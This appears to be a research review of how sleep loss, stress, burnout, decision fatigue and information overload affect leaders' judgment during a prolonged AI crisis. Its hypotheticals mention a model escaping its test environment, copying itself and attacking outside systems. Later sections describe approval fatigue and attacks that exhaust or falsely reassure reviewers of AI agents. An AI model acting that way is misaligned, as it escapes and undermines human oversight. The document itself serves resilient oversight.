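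The experiment's main weakness is that the researchers did not measure how the operations went, so it does not show that a shorter list led to worse results. Tired cadets may also have thought of problems without bothering to write them down. But that could be just as harmful in a real operation, because colleagues cannot prepare for a danger that nobody mentions. An earlier experiment that the researchers cite provides some support, because outside raters judged military officers' plans for a rescue operation to be worse when the officers were short of sleep.

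### Moral reasoning in tired cadets

*The Impact of Partial Sleep Deprivation on Moral Reasoning in Military Officers* (Olsen, Pallesen and Eid, 2010) examined how 71 Norwegian army and naval cadets reasoned about five moral dilemmas, both when rested and after five days of about 2.5 hours' sleep a night. When sleep-deprived, the cadets relied much less on moral principles and much more on existing rules. On average, they did not become more self-interested.

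The 24 cadets who reasoned most from principle when rested changed the most, becoming both more self-interested and more reliant on rules. The 23 who relied on principle least were unaffected. Some of this contrast would probably have appeared even if sleep loss had affected everyone equally, because the researchers grouped the cadets by their rested scores, and people with unusually high scores on one occasion tend to score closer to the average on the next. The results therefore don't establish that sleep loss does most harm to the best moral thinkers.

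If an organisation has a good rule for the situation, such as OpenAI's 30-minute rule, a tired person who relies on it may do better than one who reasons from scratch. Relying on rules is riskier when no rule fits or two rules conflict. The experiment's main weakness is that it measured how cadets reasoned about written dilemmas, not what they would do.

The experiment *The effects of 53 hours of sleep deprivation on moral judgment* (2007) also found changes. In *Sleep deprivation affects moral judgment*, a news release from the American Academy of Sleep Medicine, lead researcher William Killgore explains that sleep-deprived people took longer over dilemmas that involved them personally and became more permissive about which actions were appropriate. He warned against reading these changes as moral decline.

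### Why trained routines last longer

Across these studies, people continued to perform well for longest on tasks that they had practised heavily, that began with a clear external signal and that gave quick feedback. They did worse at work they had to start themselves, such as looking ahead, updating a shared picture and preparing for something that might never happen. Miller, Shattuck and Matsangas (2011), in *Sleep and Fatigue Issues in Continuous Operations*, cite a 2000 review that similarly concluded that sleep loss may spare logical tasks with fixed rules but harms creative problem-solving, replanning and the handling of competing demands. Belenky and colleagues report, for example, that soldiers awake for 90 hours could still group their shots tightly on a fixed target, but scored below 10% of normal when targets popped up at random.

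The studies do not isolate the cause of the neglect. In the artillery exercise, the tasks that soldiers neglected were often also those with the mildest consequences, so the soldiers may have been choosing what to drop as well as forgetting. Either explanation would be a problem in an AI crisis, where the most important question may be one that nobody has thought to ask. Leaders would also have few practised routines to fall back on, because they can drill the response to an alarm but not the realisation that a model has found a route the alarm does not cover.

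### Sleep and rank on real operations

Miller and colleagues surveyed 49 male US Army officers attending an infantry course and analysed the answers of 46, whose average age was 29. The officers said they had spent nearly half of their latest deployment in periods of intense activity, when they slept 3.9 hours a day. They reported sleeping 6 hours a day in moderately busy periods and 7.8 in quiet ones. This averages a little over five hours a day across the whole deployment.

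Army policy required units to have a plan for managing sleep, but about 80% of the officers had received no briefing on one. Nearly 70% thought their superiors slept less than they needed, and 47% thought the same of their subordinates. The survey's main weakness is that it relied on a convenience sample of officers recalling their own and other people's sleep. It also did not measure performance.

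Studies of a 14-day exercise at the US Army's National Training Center also found that higher-ranking soldiers slept less. Belenky and colleagues report that soldiers in the smallest units averaged between seven and eight hours a night, while those at battalion and brigade level averaged little more than four. The junior soldiers improved during the exercise, but by the end the senior ones were "droning", an army term for being able to keep going and answer questions while struggling to grasp the situation or take the initiative.

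Sleeping less to work longer may not increase output. Belenky and colleagues describe a computer model of artillery units whose members slept between four and seven hours a night. The four-hour unit fired a greater number of accurate rounds at first because it had more time to work, but by the third day its daily output had fallen below that of the seven-hour unit. The model relied on laboratory data from people who had not slept at all, so the exact day is uncertain.

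### How far the results apply to older executives

An executive who sleeps five hours a night is far better rested than the Norwegian cadets, at least at first. Van Dongen and Dinges estimated that lapses of attention build up with time awake beyond about 15.8 hours a day. The cadets were awake for about 21.5 hours a day, or some 28 excess hours over five days. An executive awake for 19 hours a day would reach the same total in about nine days. This rough comparison covers attention, not foresight or moral reasoning, and assumes that the harm keeps accumulating. In Belenky's 2003 sleep-restriction experiment, however, the performance of people with five or seven hours in bed seemed to level off, which suggests that an executive might never become as impaired as the cadets.

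Milder sleep loss seems to have milder effects on moral reasoning. *Moral decision-making at night and the impact of night work* (2024) found that people on a light schedule of night work relied less on principle at night than in the daytime. The cadets had changed in the same direction, but much more, even though the night workers' scores when rested were about as high as those of the cadets who changed most.

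Experience could help too. The most proficient artillery team had enough spare capacity to keep up its preparation and still rest in quiet periods. But the team was skilled at a job with established procedures, and nobody has comparable experience of an AI crisis. Executives would also be under strain for weeks or months, far longer than any of these experiments lasted.

The senior staff at the National Training Center are the closest match to decision-makers in a prolonged crisis. They were experienced and did their own jobs on about four hours of sleep a night for two weeks, and they appeared to lose their grasp of events. But they were not compared with a rested group, and their work was harder than that of the junior soldiers who improved. For an executive sleeping five hours a night, the most likely early effect is a modest loss of foresight and follow-through that colleagues could easily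 miss. These studies give no reliable estimate of how large that loss would be after two months.

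## Stress, burnout and decision fatigue

Besides lack of sleep, leaders in a long AI crisis may face stress, burnout and decision fatigue. These develop over different periods and call for different remedies, though people often use the terms interchangeably. Acute stress is a short-term physical and mental response to a threat or demand, and it starts within seconds. An hour's rest may relieve it but will not cure burnout, which is lasting exhaustion, detachment and reduced effectiveness after prolonged strain at work. Decision fatigue is the disputed idea that making many decisions in a row makes later ones worse, even within a single day.

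### The fast and slow stress responses

Suppose a security lead learns that a model has broken out of its test environment. Within seconds, nerves signal the adrenal glands to release adrenaline and noradrenaline, which raise the heart rate and prepare the body to act. A slower chain of hormones causes the same glands to release cortisol, which makes energy available. Cortisol usually peaks 20 to 30 minutes after the stress begins. It first acts on brain cells directly and later changes which of their genes are active, so some of its effects continue after the alarm is over.

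The prefrontal cortex, which supports planning and self-control, is especially sensitive to stress. *Urban noise-induced stress and decision-making* summarises research in which even mild stress impaired it when people had no control over the situation. Under stress, noradrenaline and related chemicals weaken the connections between prefrontal cells, and the brain relies more on habit.

Researchers often use cortisol to measure stress, but it is a poor guide to how well someone is thinking. *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions* (Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas, 2016) compared experiments that put people under stress with experiments that gave them cortisol as a drug. The drug usually raised cortisol far more than stress did, yet only stress impaired performance overall. Testing leaders' saliva might therefore show that they were under stress, but not whether their judgment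 had suffered.

### How stress affects memory, flexibility and self-control

Shields and colleagues pooled 51 studies with 2,486 participants. Most of the studies used a short, unpleasant experience to cause stress, such as giving a speech to unfriendly judges or holding a hand in ice water. The table gives the average effect in standard deviations, the same unit as in Lim and Dinges's analysis of sleep loss.

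| Ability | Effect of acute stress |
|---|---|
| Working memory, all tasks | −0.20 |
| Working memory, when there is a lot to remember | −0.30 |
| Switching between rules or ways of thinking | −0.30 |
| Ignoring distractions | −0.21 |
| Holding back an automatic response | +0.30 |

These effects are modest. A decline of 0.20 standard deviations moves a person from the middle of a group of 100 to about 42nd from the bottom. In Lim and Dinges's analysis, a night or two without sleep reduced the accuracy of working memory by 0.56. But the estimated harm from stress was larger, about 0.52 for working memory under a heavy load, in the studies that best excluded other influences such as medication and smoking. Stress had no clear effect when there was less to remember, so a leader might cope well with one problem but struggle with five at once.

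The result for flexibility matters most for judgment, but it is one of the least certain because it rests on six studies with 280 people. *Acute stress imparts a transient benefit to task-switching* found a brief improvement instead. The apparent gain in self-control is uncertain too. In a commentary on *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions*, Dang (2017) argued that Shields and colleagues had miscategorized several tasks. Shields (2017) replied in *Response* that the categories followed earlier research.

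### Stress combined with time pressure

Small losses in memory and flexibility might not lead to worse decisions, because people can compensate by paying closer attention or taking longer. *Acute stress impairs decision-making at varying levels of decision complexity* (Doroc, Yadav and Murawski, 2025) tested decisions directly with 42 university students. On one day, the students had five minutes to prepare a pitch for their dream job and five to deliver it to two unsmiling "experts" in lab coats. They then did mental arithmetic aloud for five minutes, starting again after every mistake. On another day, they did a version without observers or penalties.

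After each session, the students made 72 decisions about packing a bag. Each item had a weight and a value, and the students had to judge whether any combination would reach a target value without exceeding the weight limit. Every question had a correct answer, so the researchers could distinguish poor decisions from a change in willingness to take risks.

The paper's abstract reports that stress lowered the quality of decisions. The researchers' own popular account, Open Forum's *How does stress affect decision making?* (2026), more cautiously attributes the harm to stress combined with time pressure. Stress had no effect without time pressure, but average decision quality fell by five percentage points when the two were combined. The students also said "no" more often, as though they had become more pessimistic about finding a solution. When a solution existed, their success rate fell from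 83% to 57%, not much better than guessing.

In an AI crisis, this kind of pessimism could lead a team to overlook a workable way of containing a model. It would do less harm in decisions where "no" is the safe answer, such as whether to let a suspicious training run continue. The researchers decided to examine time pressure only after their first analysis, so the result needs replication. If it holds, giving leaders more time could help as much as calming them.

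### Stress does not reliably make people reckless

The best-known meta-analysis of stress and decision-making, by Starcke and Brand (2016), pooled 32 studies and found that choices made under stress were slightly riskier, more reward-seeking and less advantageous, by 0.17 standard deviations overall. The difference was larger, at 0.26, in tasks where taking risks was a bad strategy, and close to zero in other tasks.

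Individual experiments have produced conflicting results on even this small effect. Sokol-Hessner, Raio and colleagues (2016), in *Acute stress does not affect risky monetary decision-making*, found no change among 120 people who chose between gambles after putting a hand in ice water. *Neither Threat of Shock nor Acute Psychosocial Stress Affects Ambiguity Attitudes* extended that result to gambles with unknown odds. In *Making decisions immediately post-stress*, people took fewer risks after stress. Timing may explain some of the conflict. *Acute stress alters individual risk taking in a time-dependent manner* found people less averse to risk just after stress and more averse later in the hour. Stress does not seem to make people impatient either. *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting* pooled 11 studies and found no consistent preference for smaller, earlier rewards.

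An organisation therefore has no good reason to correct for a general bias towards or away from risk in its stressed leaders. But these experiments involved small sums of money, and leaders may react differently when their career or country is at stake.

### Soldiers in survival training

Military survival schools produce much stronger stress than a laboratory can. Trainees go through mock capture and interrogation, often with little food or sleep. In *Stress-Induced Deficits in Working Memory and Visuo-Constructive Abilities in Special Operations Soldiers*, Morgan, Doran and colleagues (2006) asked 184 soldiers to copy a complicated line drawing and later redraw it from memory. They randomly assigned each soldier to take the test before, during or after the stressful phase.

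The soldiers tested before or after the ordeal performed normally. Those tested during it copied the drawing piece by piece and remembered it poorly, which suggests that they saw the details but had trouble combining them into a whole. The soldiers who felt most detached from themselves or their surroundings remembered least. The men were trained and knew the course was an exercise, so experience and selection do not make people immune to these effects.

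Taverniers, Van Ruysseveldt and colleagues (2010), in *High-intensity stress elicits robust cortisol increases, and impairs working memory*, randomly assigned 27 Belgian Special Forces candidates to a mock prisoner-of-war exercise or a control group. The 13 who went through the exercise had worse working and visual memory immediately afterwards. The two experiments suggest that the harm can outlast the event but passes once the person has recovered.

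Other studies link stress to better performance. *A systematic review of resilient performance in defence and security settings* describes a study of 44 US soldiers by Morgan and colleagues, in which those whose cortisol rose most under interrogation also performed better, according to their instructors. *Assessment of the Levels of Oxidative Stress, Muscle Damage, and Psychomotor Abilities* found that soldiers divided their attention better after 24 and 48 hours of survival training than before it. In *Assessment of Changes in Executive Functions and Attention of Cadets*, cadets improved on an attention test after a parachute jump. Practice may explain some of these gains, and the tests measured simpler skills than making sense of an unfamiliar situation.

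Survival training does not separate the effects of stress from those of hunger and lost sleep, and it lasts only days. *The catecholamine neurotransmitter precursor tyrosine increases anger*, another survival-school study, found that cortisol rose after each of two interrogations but had returned to normal near the end of captivity. The hormonal response to a shock can evidently subside while the ordeal continues. Leaders in a two-month crisis would probably face repeated bursts of acute stress, but none of these studies measured how well people think after dozens of such bursts.

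### Whether moderate stress helps

Many people believe that performance improves with stress up to a point and then declines. This is usually called the Yerkes–Dodson law, after Robert Yerkes and John Dodson's *The Relation of Strength of Stimulus to Rapidity of Habit-Formation* (1908). In their experiment, mice had to learn to enter a white box and avoid a black one, where they received an electric shock. Yerkes and Dodson varied the strength of the shock and changed the lighting to make the boxes easier or harder to tell apart.

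In Yerkes and Dodson's experiment, mice learned faster with stronger shocks when the boxes were easy to distinguish. When the task was harder, they learned fastest with a moderate shock, and the best strength was lower for the hardest version. Only a few mice received each strength. The experiment measured how quickly they formed a habit, not stress or how well they performed something they already knew. Later psychologists stretched the result into a general law about arousal and human performance.

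Pressure could still help with some tasks, since a bored person may do better with a little of it. But Shields and colleagues offer little support for this in demanding mental work. They rated each stressor's severity from 0 to 4 and found that each extra point added about 0.13 standard deviations to the loss of working memory. Their analysis assumed a straight-line relationship, so it could have missed a small benefit from mild stress. Even so, an AI crisis would already put leaders under a lot of pressure, and the analysis gives no reason to keep them under it in the hope of sharper thinking.

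### How groups respond to threat

Key decision-makers mostly work in groups, and threat may affect how the whole group makes decisions. In *Threat-Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* (1981), Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton proposed that individuals, groups and whole organisations become rigid in similar ways under threat, using less information, concentrating control in fewer hands and repeating the responses they know best. They thought this could help when the threat is familiar, because a practised response under firm control may be the fastest solution, but could make things worse when the situation has changed fundamentally.

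An AI company that had handled several cyberattacks might treat a model's unauthorised actions as another attack by outsiders. It might leave the decision to a few executives and stop consulting the researchers who knew the model best.

Experiments support parts of the thesis. *The effects of threat on complex decision-making* cites research in which individuals were slower to change their choices under threat of electric shock, which fits the loss of flexibility that Shields and colleagues found. Gladstein and Reilly's *Group Decision Making under Threat* (1985) studied teams of management students in a business simulation. Threat reduced the information the teams used, as Staw and colleagues had predicted, but it did not concentrate control.

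Driskell and Salas's *Group Decision Making Under Stress* (1991) contradicts the prediction about control more directly. Stress made both senior and junior team members more willing to accept information from others. Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory also suggests that people facing a likely loss often gamble to avoid it, so a threatened organisation might try something drastic rather than familiar.

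Evidence from real organisations is hard to interpret because control can become concentrated for reasons other than threat, such as secrecy and legal authority. The best-supported part of the thesis is that groups under threat use less information. Leaders could guard against this by deciding in advance whose views they must hear before certain decisions.

### Burnout and slow recovery

Burnout develops over a long period and can outlast the crisis that caused it. Its effect on thinking depends heavily on its severity. People with clinical burnout are ill enough to seek treatment and often cannot work, while those with non-clinical burnout feel exhausted and cynical but still do their jobs.

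A meta-analysis by Gavelin and colleagues (2022) compared 730 patients with clinical burnout to 649 healthy people. The patients scored roughly 0.4 standard deviations lower on tests of memory, attention and executive function, a difference about twice the average effect of acute stress on working memory. Burnout may not have caused the difference, because people who already found such tasks difficult may be more likely to burn out.

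The evidence on people who are still working is weaker. Koutsimani and Montgomery (2022), in *Cognitive functioning in non-clinical burnout*, tested employees three times to find out whether burnout or poorer thinking came first. According to *Burnout in the health, social care and beyond*, an editorial on their work, they found no compelling evidence that burnout reduced cognitive ability overall, although cynicism did seem to harm spatial skills. Burnt-out employees may still do their jobs less well. *Cognitive functioning, sleep quality, and work performance in non-clinical burnout* cites a meta-analysis of 16 studies in which more exhausted workers performed worse on objective measures. They may still be able to think clearly but no longer make the effort or care about the result.

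Self-reports are also unreliable under stress and burnout. *Objective cognitive functioning in patients with stress-related disorders* notes that patients' complaints about their thinking correlate weakly or not at all with their test results. Unlike people who are short of sleep, burnt-out people may overestimate their impairment. A leader who says they can no longer think deserves help, but a cognitive test may not confirm the problem.

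*A narrative review of the physiology and health effects of burnout* reports that mental fatigue may last up to three years after a diagnosis of clinical burnout, even with treatment. Swedish guidance allows up to 12 months of sick leave for exhaustion disorder, a diagnosis close to clinical burnout, if cognitive problems persist. An organisation that loses a safety lead to burnout in the second month of a crisis should assume they will not return before the crisis ends. Guilt and moral distress may add to the exhaustion.

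### The dispute over decision fatigue

The idea of decision fatigue grew out of a theory called ego depletion. In 1998, Roy Baumeister and colleagues asked hungry students to eat radishes while resisting freshly baked chocolate biscuits. These students then gave up on an unsolvable puzzle after about 8 minutes, while students allowed to eat the biscuits persisted for about 19. Baumeister proposed that self-control draws on a limited resource, and researchers later argued that making choices uses up the same resource. A 2010 meta-analysis by Hagger and colleagues found an average depletion effect of 0.62 standard deviations.

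Much of that effect disappeared when researchers set their methods in advance and published the results whatever they were. In 2016, 23 laboratories tested 2,141 people and found an effect of 0.04, which could easily have been zero. A second project, led by Kathleen Vohs, a prominent supporter of the theory, tested more than 3,500 people in 36 laboratories and found an effect of 0.06. Defenders object that the tasks may have been too short or too easy to tire anyone, and another multi-laboratory project found a small effect of about 0.10. If depletion exists, its effect is probably smaller than the one that made the theory famous.

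The most famous evidence from outside the laboratory is a 2011 study by Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso of 1,112 rulings by Israeli parole judges. The share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% to almost zero over each session, and returned to about 65% after a food break. The researchers suggested that tired judges defaulted to the easier choice of leaving the prisoner in jail.

Critics found other explanations. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard reported that prisoners without lawyers, who were less likely to win parole, tended to come last in a session. Andreas Glöckner showed by simulation that judges could also produce much of the pattern by avoiding starting long cases just before a break. Favourable rulings took longer, so this would leave more refusals at the end of each session. These objections make such an enormous effect hard to believe, though fatigue may still have affected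 the judges' decisions.

Many later studies reported similar patterns. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* covers 23 articles, including an analysis of 605,835 earnings forecasts in which financial analysts became less accurate after issuing many forecasts in a day. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* cites research in which doctors prescribed more antibiotics as their shifts went on. But evening patients may differ from morning patients, and researchers who look for a pattern after collecting the data can interpret almost any change as fatigue.

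Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, designed a test to avoid both problems. They used 231,076 records from a Swedish medical advice line, where nurses rate how urgently each caller needs care, and set their predictions and methods before they had access to the data. They predicted that if decision fatigue were real, tired nurses would give higher urgency ratings, to be safe, and choose their own usual rating more often.

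The key comparison used 9,648 calls from the early afternoon, when the morning and afternoon shifts overlapped. The morning nurses had worked an average of 6.5 hours and taken about 26 calls, while the afternoon nurses had worked about half an hour and taken four. Both groups received calls from the same queue, more or less at random. The morning nurses' ratings were only 0.05 standard deviations higher, with a plausible range from zero to 0.10, and these nurses were not clearly more likely to choose their usual rating. A second comparison, of calls just before and just after breaks, found small differences in the opposite direction to the one predicted.

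Andersson and colleagues calculated that the results were at least 22 times more likely if fatigue had no effect than if it had the predicted one. That figure probably overstates the evidence against an effect, because their calculation treated very large effects as plausible from the start, which makes a small effect look like none. The narrow range of estimates is better evidence that any effect was tiny. Nurses gave the highest rating to about 15% of calls at 8 a.m. and 21% at midnight, probably because calls at night were more urgent, but the increase could easily be mistaken for decision fatigue.

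The study is a limited guide to an AI crisis. The nurses had software to support them, most calls lasted less than ten minutes, and the researchers measured which ratings the nurses gave, not whether those ratings were correct. A chief executive might make fewer decisions, but each would be harder, and the working day could last 16 hours.

Planners should not build schedules around decision fatigue, because there is no good evidence for limiting the number of decisions a leader makes in a day or for assuming that a decision at 4 p.m. will be worse than one at 10 a.m. Breaks are still worthwhile because they take little time and let people eat, rest and reconsider. If a leader's judgment declines late in a very long day, time awake is a better-supported explanation than the number of decisions made, and handing over to a rested colleague is a better remedy than postponing minor decisions.

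## Information overload

Research on decision fatigue gives little reason to limit how many decisions a leader makes in a day, but how fast information reaches them does matter. Information overload occurs when information arrives faster than a person or team can process it. In an AI crisis, that information might include security alerts, records of what a model did, legal advice, questions from governments and messages from worried staff.

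### Rate, not volume

In *The Influence of Task Interruption on Individual Decision Making*, Speier, Valacich and Vessey (1999) say that overload occurs when a person needs more time to process information than they have. Ten pages to read in five minutes would overload almost anyone, including people who might easily read a 300-page report in a month. Anything that slows a person down, such as lack of sleep, can therefore cause overload even if no extra messages arrive.

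Leaders can easily mistake other problems for overload. If a report is ambiguous, reading fewer reports won't settle which meaning is right. If information is missing, the leader needs to ask for more. A security lead with 400 unread alerts may badly need to know whether a model has copied itself, but clearing the alerts won't help if none of them contains the answer. Interruptions can break concentration even on a quiet day, although frequent ones also add to overload by using up time.

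### When more information makes decisions worse

*Human Information Processing* (1967), by Harold Schroder, Michael Driver and Siegfried Streufert, gives the best-known account of how information affects decisions. They argued that decisions improve with more information up to a point, then get worse. People with too little information have nothing to compare or combine, while those with too much fall back on simpler ways of thinking.

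Their research group tested this with simulations that varied the flow of information to people making a series of complex decisions. Streufert, Driver and Haun (1967), in *Components of response rate in complex decision-making*, distinguished integrated decisions, which form part of a wider plan, from unintegrated ones. The distinction matters because an overloaded team could answer every message promptly and look productive while its answers no longer formed a strategy.

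Later researchers disagreed about how general the pattern was. Jacoby and colleagues reported a similar rise and fall among consumers choosing products, but Malhotra and others challenged the result. An experiment by Hahn, Lawson and Lee (1992) suggests a reason for the conflict. When people were short of time, more information improved their decisions up to a point and then made them worse, but without time pressure it kept improving them. This supports defining overload by rate, and means that giving leaders more time can work as well as giving them less to read.

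The experiments do not establish a safe number of reports per day, because the turning point depends on the person, the task and the time available. Leaders also cannot rely on noticing when they have passed it. In a 1974 experiment by Chervany and Dickson, people who received more raw data made worse production decisions but had more confidence in them.

### The cost of interruptions

Speier and colleagues ran two experiments with 238 students, who solved production-management problems on a computer. From time to time the screen cleared and a message appeared saying that the student's manager wanted a particular figure, which the student had to find before returning to the original problem.

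On simple problems, such as looking up machine workloads, interrupted students were as accurate as the others and took 91 seconds instead of 110. The researchers suggest that interruptions made them concentrate on the few facts they needed. On complex problems, such as ranking six warehouse sites by several kinds of cost, four interruptions raised the average time from 608 to 761 seconds. These times exclude answering the manager, so students spent the extra two and a half minutes recovering their train of thought.

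The second experiment used only complex problems. Students who had 12 interruptions took 1,703 seconds, about twice as long as those who had four. They also rushed the manager's questions and answered them less accurately. Interruptions that required unrelated data slowed students more than those that used the data already in front of them. A leader may therefore lose less time by handling all the legal questions together than by switching between law, engineering and the press.

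The interruptions harmed accuracy much less than speed. Four interruptions reduced accuracy on complex problems by about 0.05 standard deviations, and students with 12 interruptions scored about 0.17 standard deviations lower than those with four. But the students could take as long as they needed. A leader with a deadline might have to decide before refocusing on the problem, and a call from a minister would be harder to ignore than the messages the students received from a fictional manager.

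### Messages between governments in 1914

In *The 1914 Case*, the political scientist Ole Holsti (1965) studied communication in the five weeks between the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand and the outbreak of the First World War, using published diplomatic documents from Austria-Hungary, Britain, France, Germany and Russia. In a later summary, quoted in *The Impact of Crisis-Induced Stress on Decision Making* (George, 1986), Holsti reported "a vast increase in communication" as stress grew. Leaders often ignored or rejected information that did not fit their expectations, and paid more attention to the immediate effects of their actions than to later ones.

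Leaders also changed how they communicated. *Crisis Management* (Shapiro and Gilbert, 1975) reports Holsti's finding that, of 1,530 messages between governments from 27 June to 28 July, only 4.8% went directly from one country's top decision-makers to another's. In the last seven days of the crisis, the share rose to 9.3%. Shapiro and Gilbert interpret this as a way to avoid overloaded channels and the distortion that occurs when officials relay messages. But leaders would probably write to each other more often as war approached even if their diplomats were coping well.

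Direct contact did not prevent confusion. CircleID (2014) blames the volume and speed of telegrams for messages crossing, including some between the German Kaiser and the Russian Tsar on 29 and 30 July. Ministers also let important details go unchallenged. Holsti cites the historian Luigi Albertini's account that the Tsar added the Baltic fleet by hand while approving plans to mobilise part of his forces on 25 July. None of his ministers pointed out that this was a hostile act towards Germany. They may have been too busy to notice, or unwilling to correct him.

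The 1914 study is therefore weak evidence that overload led to war. Holsti counted the messages but acknowledged that he had not found a way to define overload numerically, so he could not show that they exceeded what each government could handle. Research by Suedfeld and Tetlock (1977) suggests that simpler thinking is not inevitable in a crisis. They rated the complexity of leaders' messages by how many distinctions each message drew and how well it connected them. Complexity fell at the climax of the 1914 crisis but rose at the climax of the Cuban missile crisis in 1962. Of the five crises they studied, the two that ended in war had lower complexity overall than the three that did not, but leaders who had already decided to fight may have had less reason to write subtle messages.

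### Why a small slowdown can cause a long delay

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, shows why overload can develop suddenly. Suppose λ items arrive each hour and a leader can clear μ. In the simplest model, items arrive at random, handling times also vary at random, and the leader takes items in order. An item then takes an average of 1/(μ − λ) hours from arrival to completion. The table shows what happens when eight items arrive each hour.

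| Items the leader can clear per hour | Average handling time | Average number of unfinished items | Average time to clear an item | Share taking over 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 min | 4 | 30 min | 37% |
| 9 | 6 min 40 s | 8 | 1 hour | 61% |
| 8.2 | 7 min 19 s | 40 | 5 hours | 90% |

In the last row, the leader spends only 79 seconds longer on each item than in the first, but the average delay is ten times as long. Items that arrive at random tend to bunch together, and the leader needs spare time to clear each bunch before the next. A leader who can handle ten items an hour has 12 spare minutes in every hour, but that falls to about a minute and a half if the leader can handle only 8.2.

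The last column matters for alarms. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, an alarm that waited in such a queue would often miss the deadline, even if the leader was well rested. Urgent items need to go to the front, but this makes everything else wait longer, and it works only if someone has recognised which items are urgent.

Fatigue could easily have an effect of this size. The performance of the students in Angus and Heslegrave's study fell by about 30% over one sleepless night. If a leader slowed from ten items an hour to seven while eight arrived, the backlog would grow by about one item an hour.

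The five-hour figure is a long-run average, and a backlog that started from zero could take weeks to reach it. One bad day would do less damage than a long period of slightly slower work. Real leaders also change how they work when they fall behind. Shapiro and Gilbert summarise researcher James Miller's list of ways organisations cope, such as skipping items, making errors, putting work off, handling only certain categories, giving less precise answers and opening parallel channels. An overloaded leader might therefore have no visible backlog because they have only glanced at important items or skipped them.

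By the same formula, a filter that reduced the load on the leader in the last row from eight items an hour to seven would cut the average delay from five hours to 50 minutes.

### AI as a source of overload

AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, can produce reports and requests much faster than people can check them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes supervisors who must follow large amounts of varied information while repeatedly approving an agent's next step. They can develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to what they approve. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) warns that too many plausible AI suggestions may also leave people confused or unable to choose. During an AI crisis, a team might have to check ten well-written explanations of an incident instead of two.

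The most direct evidence of strain comes from a Boston Consulting Group (BCG) survey of 1,488 full-time US workers. *'AI brain fry' is real* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that work requiring close oversight of AI was associated with 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. According to ITPro, the researchers attribute the strain to workers monitoring more outcomes from more tools in the same amount of time, which fits the definition of overload by rate.

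The survey cannot show that AI oversight caused the difference. The Decoder's *Study warns of "AI Brain Fry" as workers hit cognitive limits* notes that all the data are self-reported and that BCG advises companies on adopting AI. Only 14% of the AI users reported the mental fatigue that the researchers call "AI brain fry", though those who did also reported 39% more major errors. People who used AI to replace repetitive tasks had 15% lower burnout scores.

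The survey is also a poor guide to senior leaders. People in management and leadership roles reported very low levels of this fatigue, according to the CHRO Association, a body for heads of human resources. Leaders' staff may supervise the agents for them. If so, overload in an AI crisis would probably affect the security team first, and executives might learn of it only when a warning failed to reach them.

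People can approve fewer individual actions without supervising AI agents less well. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by Anthropic which suggest that experienced users let agents proceed automatically more often but also interrupt them more often. A security team might do better to approve an agent's plan and stop the agent when it departs from the plan than to answer hundreds of routine requests, but only if the team notices the departure.

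### What an AI filter can hide

AI assistants can also reduce overload by sorting alerts, removing duplicates and summarising long reports. But people may rely on them too heavily, a tendency called automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes research, partly from aviation, in which people both overlooked problems that a system failed to flag and acted on its wrong advice. A leader who reads only summaries is especially prone to overlooking problems, because a summary doesn't show what it leaves out.

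People also check less when checking is hard work. The same report describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with help from an AI system. They corrected fewer of its mistakes when doing so took extra effort or when they had more favourable attitudes to AI. A tired leader facing a deadline would be strongly tempted to accept a summary as it stood.

Even an accurate summary can omit what the leader most needs to know. Two engineers may disagree about why a model attacked an outside system, and a summary may give only the more common view. It may also leave out caveats about the cause. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) warns that AI advice can lack such caution and that automation bias may make this worse. A filter that judges alerts one at a time can discard five minor alerts that would be alarming together.

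In an AI crisis, the system that sorts reports could be the one under investigation or could share that system's faults. Attackers might also exploit the filter. The Singapore Consensus describes work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down with approval requests or reassure them with harmless-looking summaries. An organisation should be able to sort its most important reports without the suspect model, even if that is slower.

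Asking the AI to explain itself is not a reliable safeguard. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the answer was easier than solving the problem alone. A summary that links each claim to the original log entry should therefore be safer than one that adds a paragraph of reasoning. *Trusting the Tool* also cites evidence that people rely less on AI if they decide before they see its recommendation. A leader could first take a minute or two to write down a provisional view of an alarm.

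### How a dissenting report can reach the top

Human filters have similar faults. George describes how groups pressure members who raise disturbing questions, and how close-knit groups can lose their critical judgment more subtly, as members reassure each other that they are right. Groups under threat also tend to use less information. Shapiro and Gilbert cite a 1957 hypothesis that organisations pay little attention to warnings of threats they have never experienced, and many warnings in an AI crisis would be of this kind.

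One remedy is to check what the filter rejects. Suppose it discards 200 reports a day, five of them wrongly, and a rested reader examines 20 of the discarded reports at random. The reader has about a 41% chance of finding at least one of the five on a given day, and about a 98% chance over a week. Random checks would therefore reveal a filter that keeps making mistakes, but each wrongly discarded report would have only a 10% chance of being found.

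Someone with an urgent warning needs a way to bypass the filter. An organisation could let certain staff send a leader a short, unedited report that neither managers nor an AI system could block, and require the leader to answer it. The number of these reports would need a strict limit. In the queue example, two extra items in a 12-hour day would raise the average delay from 60 to 72 minutes for a leader who could clear nine items an hour. A leader who could clear only 8.2 an hour would have almost no capacity for them, so the ordinary filter has to remove enough routine work first.

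Nobody has tested this arrangement in an AI crisis. Its success would depend partly on whether staff believed they could use it without damaging their careers, and on whether the leader had enough time and sleep to take an unwelcome report seriously.

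## Moral pressure and choices between bad outcomes

Even a well-rested, well-informed leader can find it hard to decide when every option would harm someone. Shutting down an AI model that hospitals rely on could endanger patients, but leaving it running could endanger many more people. Such choices can delay a response when hours matter, and can trouble leaders for years afterward.

### Five kinds of strain

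People often use "stress" for several kinds of strain that have different causes and need different remedies.

| Strain | What it is | Example from an AI crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Moral distress | Knowing or believing what is right while feeling unable to do it | A safety lead thinks a model should stay offline, but the board orders a restart |
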